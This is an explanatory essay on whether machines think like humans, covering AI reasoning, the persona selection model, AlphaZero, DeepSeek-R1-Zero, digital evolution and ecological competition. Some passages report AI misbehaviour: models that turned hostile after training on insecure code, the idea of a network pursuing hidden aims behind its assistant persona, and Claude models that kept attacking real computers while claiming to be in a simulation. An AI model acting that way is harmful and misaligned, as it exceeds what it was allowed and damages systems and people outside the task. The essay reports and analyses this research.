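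On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (β_M = −0.66).

Some people evidently gave up early. The quickest quarter of their failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models tended to keep writing. Their failed attempts at these puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful attempts of similar length. On a relational reasoning task, their failed attempts contained more repetition.

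Wang explains this with the idea, also central to Griffiths's work, that thinking further is worthwhile only if the likely improvement outweighs the time and effort it takes. A volunteer who is stuck on a puzzle could be doing something else, whereas a model has no other use for the time, and its training may have rewarded long answers for reasons unrelated to whether they were right. If so, the difference comes from what each gives up by thinking longer, as Griffiths would expect.

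The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. Intuitive reasoning about everyday situations gave results in the same direction as the puzzles. When Wang analysed people and models separately on relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups, although each model had made only five to eight errors. Each model tried each problem only once, so the analysis compares different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. The four models with the most data failed 80% to 95% of the grid puzzles that Wang could score. We don't know whether stronger models would persist in the same way.

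### Gaps that close

Language models' abilities are still very uneven by human standards. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents, working without help, completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An engineer who was good at one of these jobs would probably not be so bad at the other. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, and the coding tasks may have been harder.

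Language models' profile of abilities can also change within months. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. People could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. With a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The gap in March was therefore weak evidence that language models lack a human ability to make sense of new situations.

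A gap between people's and models' scores is therefore weak evidence of a lasting difference in kind. Companies may not yet have trained their models to do the task, or the test setup may suit people better. The jump from 70.3% to 100%, for example, came from changing the setup around the same model. A closing gap is equally weak evidence that machines have become more like us, because they may have found another way to do the task. Nor can one bad score establish that AI is a "strange intelligence", as Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict it will be. If they are right, the strangeness should remain in some form as scores improve.

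### How machines do mathematics

People and machines now work on many of the same open problems in mathematics, so their results can be compared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cautions in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that counting solutions to problems on existing lists is a crude way to measure progress. By that measure, progress since then has been enormous. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

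In mathematics, djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single exceptions that refute a conjecture about every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might suspect that machines rely on brute search because a computer can try far more candidates than a person can. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes two conjectures that were refuted by counterexamples in July 2026, one of them 153 years old.

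The count is good evidence against the crudest version of the suspicion, but it tells us little about how the machines found their results, since a proof can also come from a huge search. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Pierucci and colleagues, it used about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages. No group of mathematicians works like that, but the result was still a proof, with a version for a computer proof checker. Mathematicians accept only certain kinds of argument, so two very different minds could produce finished work that looks much the same.

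### A character learned from text

Language models seem most human-like in conversation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by distinguishing the network from the character it produces. To predict the next word of a story in which David wants the same job as his former colleague Linda, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. It learns to simulate many characters this way, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character rather than with the underlying network.

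This account makes unusual predictions about training. When a company trains a model to give a certain reply, the network also learns what sort of character would give it. In the strictest version, training works like updating a probability:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

Suppose, for illustration, that the network initially assigns a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer would put a security flaw in a piece of code half the time, and an honest one would do so by accident 1% of the time. After one example of flawed code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to about a third. Marks and colleagues think this strict version goes somewhat too far, but something like it does happen. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared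 when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because an honest programmer might write it on request. In another experiment, training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to write that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

There is also evidence inside the networks. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one feature strongly controls the malicious behaviour that follows such training, and the same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Other researchers found that a pattern of activity distinguishing the Assistant from other characters was already present before the training that produces assistants.

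The Assistant also makes the mistake of speaking as if it were human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Another Claude model, when asked why humans crave sugar, described how "our ancestors" had evolved to seek it out.

Some mistakes are much less human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". One answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues think that in such cases the network simulates a human-like character but lacks the ability to do it well, just as a character in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C because the author is bad at science. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and much of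 the rest can be explained as poor simulation.

If the theory is right, the Assistant inherited its likeness to us rather than converging on it. But the theory makes human-like motives more plausible, at least in the Assistant. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

### What might be underneath

A rival view is that the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. Its supporters picture the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a friendly mask. An actor playing Hamlet could use the performance to campaign for higher pay, which would surprise someone who knew only Hamlet's character. The shoggoth would be harder to predict than the actor because its aims might not be human.

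At the opposite extreme, the network has no aims and is more like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. Marks and colleagues also describe a position in between. If a company trains a model to keep users talking, the network might learn to switch between characters until it finds one the user likes. None of the characters would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would act as if it wanted to.

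The evidence does not decide between these views. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file. A network that pursued its own aims behind the assistant persona might have done something more purposeful. In another test, the user promised to toss a coin and give Claude Sonnet 4.5 an enjoyable probability question if it came up heads, or a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. When the researchers had the model continue the user's message, it wrote that the coin had come up heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the network before assistant training usually gave each side about an even chance.

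The preference had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or it may only have learned to write conversations that turn out the way the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues don't think results like these are strong evidence for either explanation.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how long their account will remain useful. Chess programs that learn purely from rewards pursue goals without imitating any character, so more reward-based training could weaken the influence of human characters on language models. *The persona selection model*, the LessWrong version of their essay, lists how anyone would notice if this began to happen as an open question. They saw no sign of it in 2025, although companies greatly increased such training that year.

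A more recent case shows how hard it is to tell whether models reason as people do. In 2026 Anthropic investigated several tests of hacking ability in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but could reach real computers because of a mistake in the setup. Pierucci and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic made the truth clearer, the model did not reliably stop attacking. Another model decided that it was using a complete replica of the internet. A person who wanted to finish a task might rationalise in the same way. But Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning, and weak evidence from inside the models suggested that they were less sure than they sounded.

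### Distinctions with no human concept

None of these theories covers distinctions that a model uses but humans have no concept for. Pierucci and colleagues call these distinctions xeno-representations, from the Greek for "stranger", and call the study of them xeno-interpretability.

Their argument that there is room for such distinctions is a matter of counting. Any property of a network's internal state divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. If there are N possible states, there are

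2^N

ways to divide them. Take a tiny network with ten units that are each either on or off. It has 1,024 possible states, and therefore about 10^308 possible properties. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, only about 10^148 different descriptions of up to 100 characters exist, so nearly all of the properties have no description that short. If the number of states is infinite, the result is stricter. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the properties of an infinite set cannot, so some of them have no finite description at all.

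The mathematics is correct, but it does not show that machines think in ways we can't understand. The argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's count of possible minds, because nearly all of the 10^308 properties are arbitrary collections of states that no network would use. It also applies to brains, which have far more possible states than ten switches do, yet nobody concludes that most human thoughts are beyond human understanding.

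Pierucci and colleagues describe it as an empirical question whether trained models have any representations that lie outside human concepts. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the model does. Their examples are hypothetical, such as a single feature that responds to a false promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception in a law and a late branch in a computer program. The word "surprise" would describe these only roughly, and the model might be tracking something more exact.

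Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument for why nobody has found an unnamed concept in a network. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and search the network for a pattern that matches it, so they are unlikely to find a concept that has no name. Marks and colleagues admit that their own evidence has a similar weakness, since the patterns a network learned from human text may be the easiest to interpret. Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose starting with the network. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs in many contexts, change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and only then try to describe it.

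Even then, failing to find the words would not prove that none exist. Anthropic found a feature for adding 6 and 9 that was active in a table of astronomical observations, a list of business costs and a reference to a chemistry journal. Someone who saw only those examples could easily have mistaken it for a concept that no human has.

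## What do machines become when humans guide them less?

Self-taught game-playing systems, language models rewarded only for results, and evolving programs all receive less human guidance than ordinary chatbots, so they give a better idea of what machines become by themselves. People still influenced all of them by choosing at least the task, the environment or the starting point.

### Chess without human games

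In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero then learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) the same way, and became better than any person at all three.

AlphaZero has a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position z, the network f produces two outputs:

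p, v = f(z)

Here p gives a probability for each possible next move, and v is the expected result of the game. The search uses these estimates to explore how play might continue, and usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. The network starts with random numbers, so its early play is nonsense. People supplied the rules, the definition of a win, the design of the network and the search procedure.

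In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position. Many of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that judges positions by rules people wrote. As in the studies that predict brain recordings from a network, the researchers looked for weights that would recover each concept's value from a layer's activity, for every layer and at many stages of training. If the weights recovered the value in new positions, but the same method failed on the raw board or an untrained network, AlphaZero had probably learned to calculate something close to the concept.

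AlphaZero had learned many human chess concepts. The values it gave the pieces settled near those in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, affected its judgement of a position early in training. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, examined games between versions from different stages before he saw these results and described much the same order. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the study's 2021 preprint, also reports his impression that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term positional play, as many human beginners do.

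AlphaZero's concepts did not always grow closer to human ones as it improved. Its representation of threats matched Stockfish's formula more closely at first, then less closely. It may have moved beyond the human version of the concept, or begun to store the same information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The researchers could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. They also tested only whether information was present, not whether AlphaZero used it.

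AlphaZero's choice of opening moves developed differently from ours. One measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

AlphaZero began by choosing evenly among all 20 legal first moves, which gives an entropy of 4.32 bits. Its entropy then fell to an average of 2.86 bits, as varied as choosing evenly among about seven moves. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, equivalent to little more than one move, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to nearly four. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records cover relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's include the games it played as a beginner.

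Separate training runs of AlphaZero also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, many experts now consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. The rules of chess seem to have led every network to similar piece values, but which reply each network preferred seems to have depended on chance.

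AlphaZero shares concepts with human chess players but uses a different method. It examines far more positions than a person could, though far fewer than older chess programs did.

### Ideas that grandmasters could learn

A search for human concepts cannot find an idea that humans have never had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from AlphaZero's own decisions. They compared the line of play that it chose with lines that it considered and rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a pattern v in the network that was stronger throughout the chosen line:

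minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line, and z⁻ is its activity along a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps the pattern simple. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, to test whether the concept could be taught. This stage removed 97.6% of them. They then kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from grandmasters' games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

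Four grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, they solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
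| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop in the natural way. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, and only then put it on the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a weakness that would later let White give up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White would then keep developing pieces, with no immediate attack. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they had not combined them like this. A grandmaster called part of another plan based on the same concept "not natural".

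The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. The concept involved using extra space while behind in material. The researchers suggest that people give more priority to getting the king to safety, and that this player may have needed more examples.

The gains are encouraging, but four people are too few to measure the effect precisely. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, and the lessons may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

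The study is good evidence that a machine can find ideas that experts do not know but can learn. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, these ideas are unfamiliar, but people can follow them once they see them, unlike distinctions for which humans could have no concept. But the researchers chose concepts that another network could learn from examples, so we cannot tell from the results how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The discarded candidates are not evidence that most of it is beyond human understanding, since many were familiar or useless.

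### Reasoning rewarded only for results

Go and chess have fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics and programming problems also have answers that a computer can check, so a company can train a language model by rewarding it only for correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way.

It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human text. The usual next step is to show such a model worked examples, but DeepSeek skipped it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules rewarded the model for a correct answer and for keeping its reasoning between two markers. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training strengthened those that did better than the group's average:

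advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns one point, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The formula doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the score of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model also began to check its work, try other approaches and write things like "Wait, let me reconsider". DeepSeek had not shown it worked examples of this, but the base model had probably read many written by people, so the training may have strengthened a human habit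 rather than invented a new one.

People also guided the form of R1-Zero's output. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a template that required the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning was still often hard to read, and it mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese.

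Mixing English and Chinese departed from how people usually write, but it stayed close to human language, and bilingual people also switch between languages. The mixing does not imply unfamiliar concepts either, because a term like "prime number" means the same in both languages.

DeepSeek then set out to make the model's reasoning easier to read. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, it collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. Some were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek also added a reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, whose length closely tracked the time people needed for different kinds of problem, is therefore readable partly because of deliberate correction.

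### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect machines to move much further from human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from what happens when they act. Human data is limited, but an agent produces new data as long as it keeps acting, and that data can become harder as the agent improves. They expect experience to eventually "dwarf the scale of human data" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

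They also argue that human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thought. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes them as saying, "More efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist, using non-human languages". Such a language might use symbols or continuously varying numbers. An agent would test its reasoning against what it observed, so it could drop a human assumption that made bad predictions.

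The first part of this argument is plausible, since human language developed for people to speak to each other and a machine thinking privately doesn't need to be understood. But even if a better medium exists, training may not find it. A model that starts with human text already has a medium that works, and small changes may not lead to a very different one. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is weak evidence of drift, and its template required it to reason in written text anyway.

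AlphaZero only partly supports Silver and Sutton's argument. It learned without human games and found plans that grandmasters had missed, but it also arrived at many human concepts. A non-human language could likewise express some familiar ideas. Their case is therefore stronger that machines will develop unfamiliar methods than that they will form concepts nobody could understand.

A fairer test would start without human text. Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try this. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, says the company will use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. AlphaZero could play millions of games quickly and got a definite result from each one. Learning this way is harder outside games because most work gives slower and less certain feedback.

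### Parasites in a computer's memory

People can run evolution on a computer without even setting a goal. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs in a computer's memory copied themselves with random changes. When the memory filled up, a part of the system called the reaper removed old or defective programs. Ray wrote the first program, the instructions that programs were built from, and the reaper, but he gave the programs no task.

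The first program could only copy itself. Ray (1995) reports that its descendants included parasites, hosts that were immune to them, and hyper-parasites. A parasite ran a neighbour's copying code instead of its own. Ray (1996) describes how, when a parasite tried to run a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite captured the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself, so that it could produce two offspring at once. This could quickly eliminate the parasites.

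Some hyper-parasites then evolved to reproduce only in groups, by passing control of the copying process from one to another. That made them vulnerable to cheats, which placed themselves between cooperating programs and briefly took control to get their own code copied.

These relationships resemble ones in nature, although Ray's biological names may make the resemblance seem closer than it is. They also have little in common with human thought. Tierra's programs had to survive alongside each other in a limited space, as many living things do, but nothing in their world rewarded planning or abstract reasoning.

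### Many routes to one function

Stephen Jay Gould's claim that life would turn out differently if it started again is hard to test on Earth, but researchers can restart digital evolution as often as they like. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did so in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using Avida, another world of self-copying programs.

Each population began with identical programs of 50 instructions that could copy themselves but could not perform any logic function. A program that evolved one of nine functions received extra energy, which let it run and reproduce faster. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and writes a 1 wherever they match. For example, the shorter strings 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. The only logic instruction available was "not and", and EQU requires at least five uses of it, combined correctly with many other instructions.

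The EQU function evolved in 23 of 50 populations of programs. In principle, 16 mutations could have produced it, but the lines of descent took between 51 and 721 steps. The first programs to perform EQU were between 49 and 356 instructions long, and the function depended on at least 17 instructions in one and 43 in another. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of these programs, so no single simpler function had to be present immediately before EQU appeared.

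Some routes to EQU included harmful mutations. In one population, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's fitness. The next mutation produced EQU, which disappeared when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation.

Evolution found its own route to EQU, but the researchers had made it easier to reach by rewarding simpler functions. They tried 36 other sets of rewards, each leaving out one or two of these functions, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. However, they found that complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones only if selection also favoured the simpler ones.

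### Similar fighters, different code

In a more recent experiment, the challenge changed as the programs improved. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. Warriors can overwrite each other's instructions, and the last one running wins. The paper's title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

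Each of 96 runs began with a different human-written warrior. In every round, the system evolved a new warrior to beat earlier winners. In the full version, the new warrior had to face all of them at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and changed existing ones, and the system kept those that fought best. It saved good warriors that used different amounts of memory and ran different numbers of parallel processes, to avoid settling on one strategy too soon.

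The score rewarded a warrior both for surviving and for eliminating others:

fitness = Σ (N / T) × A_i / Σ A_j

The first sum runs over the T steps of a battle between N warriors. A_i is 1 while warrior i is alive and 0 afterwards, and Σ A_j is the number of warriors still alive. In a battle between two warriors, one earns twice as much per step once the other is dead.

The researchers then tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that played no part in the evolution. Later winners beat or tied more of them. The winners' patterns of results also became more alike across the 96 runs, while their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

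So behaviour converged only weakly, and code did not converge. The convergence in behaviour did not appear in every run and became clear only when the researchers combined many runs. If it kept slowing in the same way, full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

Some of the similarity may also come from how they measured behaviour. Two warriors that each beat half of their opponents might have no results in common, but two that each beat 90% must get the same result against at least 80%. So as warriors improve, their results have to become more alike, even if they fight in different ways. The measure of code compares the text of the programs, so it can miss similarities between pieces of code that look different but work the same way.

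Human influence was stronger here than in Tierra or Avida, because the language model was trained on human text and the first opponents were human designs. But that training gave the model little skill at writing warriors. A warrior it wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7% of human-written ones on average.

### What the task leaves open

| System | What the task or environment rewarded | What became alike | What still varied |
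|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Winning under fixed rules | Piece values and other chess concepts | Choice between equally good openings |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Correct answers in a set format | Habits of checking familiar from human writing | Language of the reasoning |
| Tierra | Copying oneself in limited memory | Relationships like those between hosts and parasites | Ways of exploiting other programs |
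| Avida | Exact logic functions | EQU, in 23 of 50 populations | Code and route |
| Digital Red Queen | Surviving against many opponents | Results against new opponents, weakly | Code |

In these cases, systems became alike mainly in features that the task rewarded or its rules made useful, and they varied where different choices worked equally well. This fits the idea behind contravariance, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. It also explains why one system can look human in some ways and alien in others. AlphaZero needs some estimate of a queen's value, but the rules do not require it to learn openings in the order people did.

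A machine can reach a human idea even when its task is not a human one. A queen is more useful than a pawn because it can move to more squares, whether or not anyone has written that down. But people invented chess and kept playing it partly because it suits human minds. A game in which good play followed no pattern people could learn would probably not have lasted for centuries. Training a machine on such a game might produce fewer familiar concepts, so chess may overstate how often machines that learn with less human guidance will think of things as we do.

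One way to test this would be to have machines teach themselves many randomly generated games, each hard enough to require concepts, and then see how many of the machines' concepts people could learn. If people could learn about as many as they can from chess machines, it would matter little that humans invented chess.

Human influence can also return after training. DeepSeek's corrections to R1-Zero made its reasoning easier for people to read, and other companies have the same reason to prefer models that customers can understand. Machines may therefore become more humanlike both because they solve problems from a human-built world and because people choose which products to keep. This influence mainly affects machines' concepts and language, not their motives or needs.

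## What does ecology say about species that share a niche?

Two kinds of creature compete if they need the same limited resources, whether or not they think alike. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition for more than a century, mostly in plants and in animals that think little. The American naturalist Joseph Grinnell wrote in 1904 that if two species in the same region have about the same food habits, "one will crowd out the other". Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, shortened this to "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He chose those words partly because each is ambiguous, and nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits.

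### What a niche is

Grinnell used "niche" mainly for the kind of place that suits a species. The California thrasher, for example, has short wings and a long, curved bill that suit it to feeding on the ground under dense shrubs. In 1927 the British ecologist Charles Elton used the word for what an animal does in its community, especially what it eats and what eats it. In Elton's sense, white and black rhinoceroses have different niches even if they live on the same plain, because the white rhinoceros crops grass with its wide mouth and the black rhinoceros picks at thorny bushes with its pointed lips.

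In *Concluding Remarks*, Hutchinson (1957) defined the niche mathematically. Suppose an aquatic animal can survive and reproduce only within certain ranges of temperature and salinity. If the two factors act independently, the conditions it can live in form a rectangle on a graph of temperature against salinity. A third factor turns the rectangle into a box, and adding every other factor that matters gives a shape with many dimensions. Hutchinson called this shape the fundamental niche, and it contains all the conditions in which the species could persist without competitors. The realised niche is the part that the species keeps when competitors are present.

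Two small crustaceans in the British Isles show the difference. *Gammarus pulex* is common in the rivers of England and much of mainland Scotland. *Gammarus deubeni* lives in fresh water in Ireland, Orkney and Shetland, where *G. pulex* is absent, so fresh water is part of its fundamental niche. Where *G. pulex* is present, *G. deubeni* lives mostly in brackish water, which it tolerates better than *G. pulex* does. *G. pulex* can reproduce two or three times as fast as *G. deubeni*.

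### Gause's experiments

In *The Struggle for Existence*, the Russian biologist G. F. Gause (1934) tested competition between two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria. He put 20 *P. aurelia*, 20 *P. caudatum*, or 20 of each into small tubes of salt solution. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge to sink the animals, poured off the old liquid, and added a fixed amount of fresh bacteria. He also removed a tenth of each culture for counting.

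Because *P. aurelia* is less than half the size of *P. caudatum*, Gause compared their total volumes instead of their numbers. In one version of the experiment, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units when grown alone and *P. caudatum* at 64. Doubling the bacteria roughly doubled both figures, which showed that food limited the populations. When Gause put the species together, both grew for about five days, until they were eating all the food. Then *P. caudatum* declined and eventually disappeared. In these experiments, one species always displaced the other completely.

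*P. aurelia* had an advantage in these tubes because the bacteria produced waste that slowed *P. caudatum* down. In later work with other bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* better tolerated the waste that builds up in a crowded tube, so the winner depended on which trait mattered more. *P. caudatum* could survive alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast, while the other two ate mostly floating bacteria.

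### The competition equations

Gause analysed his results with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had developed separately:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN/dt is how fast each one changes. The growth rate r is how quickly a species would multiply if it had unlimited room. K is its carrying capacity, the population the environment can sustain without competitors. α₁₂ is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, compared with the effect of one more member of species 1. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of species 2 take up as much of species 1's room as one of its own members. α₂₁ is the equivalent measure of the effect of species 1 on species 2.

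Two species' effects on each other can be very unequal, and they need not involve food. Gause also grew two yeasts together without air. Both stop growing when the alcohol they produce starts to kill their buds, even though plenty of sugar is left. Per unit of volume, the slower-growing yeast held back brewer's yeast 3.15 times as much as brewer's yeast held back itself. Brewer's yeast held back the slower-growing yeast only 0.44 times as much as that yeast held back itself.

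Now suppose that species 2 has filled the environment, so its population is K₂, and a few members of species 1 arrive. The first equation shows that they can increase only if K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. The same reasoning applies to a few members of species 2 arriving where species 1 is established. Both species can therefore recover from low numbers, and coexist stably, if

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ < K₂/K₁

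These three cases use invented numbers:

| K₁ | K₂ | Both α | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 667 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.2 | 417 | 2,917 |

In the first case, each species loses a third of the population it would have alone. In the second case, species 2 can reach a population of 3,000, which takes up as much room as 1,500 members of species 1. The environment has room for only 1,000 members of species 1, so species 1 disappears. In the third case, species 2 takes up the room of fewer than 600 members of species 1, and species 1 survives in reduced numbers.

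Species 1 is the same in the first two cases, and each rival affects it just as much, but it dies out because there are more rivals. With K₁ at 1,000, species 1 survives only if α₁₂ is below 1 when K₂ is 1,000, below 0.33 when K₂ is 3,000, and below 0.1 when K₂ is 10,000. A weaker species can therefore survive less overlap as its rival's capacity grows.

That conclusion holds only if each member of species 2 keeps taking as much from species 1 as before. If species 2 became more numerous because its members shrank and each ate a third as much, α₁₂ would fall as K₂ rose, and species 1 might be no worse off.

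If neither half of the condition holds, each species can keep the other out, and the winner depends on their starting numbers. Results can also be unpredictable for reasons that are harder to identify. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions the survivor varied. Hardin thought it was far from clear how to interpret this result.

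### Surviving on the least

The growth rates don't appear in the condition for coexistence, yet they seem to have decided the outcome of Gause's *Paramecium* experiment. He divided the carrying capacities, 105 by 64, to estimate that *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as the same volume of *P. aurelia*. This makes α₁₂ equal to K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ equal to K₂/K₁. With these values, the equations don't predict that either species will exclude the other, and any mixture that used all the food would stay as it was.

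But Gause was also removing a tenth of the animals every day. *P. aurelia* grew faster, so it replaced its losses and also took some of the food that *P. caudatum* needed to recover.

The ecologist David Tilman later proposed a rule that covers such cases. As Simha (2022) states it, if several species compete for the same resource, the one that can persist at the lowest level of it will outcompete the others. Ecologists write this level as R*. In Gause's tubes, it is roughly the share of the food supply that must remain unclaimed for a species to replace its losses:

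R* = daily loss / r

With a daily loss of 0.1 and Gause's growth rates of 1.12 and 0.79, R* is about 9% for *P. aurelia* and 13% for *P. caudatum*. Once *P. aurelia* had reduced the unclaimed share below 13%, *P. caudatum* began to decline, while *P. aurelia* could still grow.

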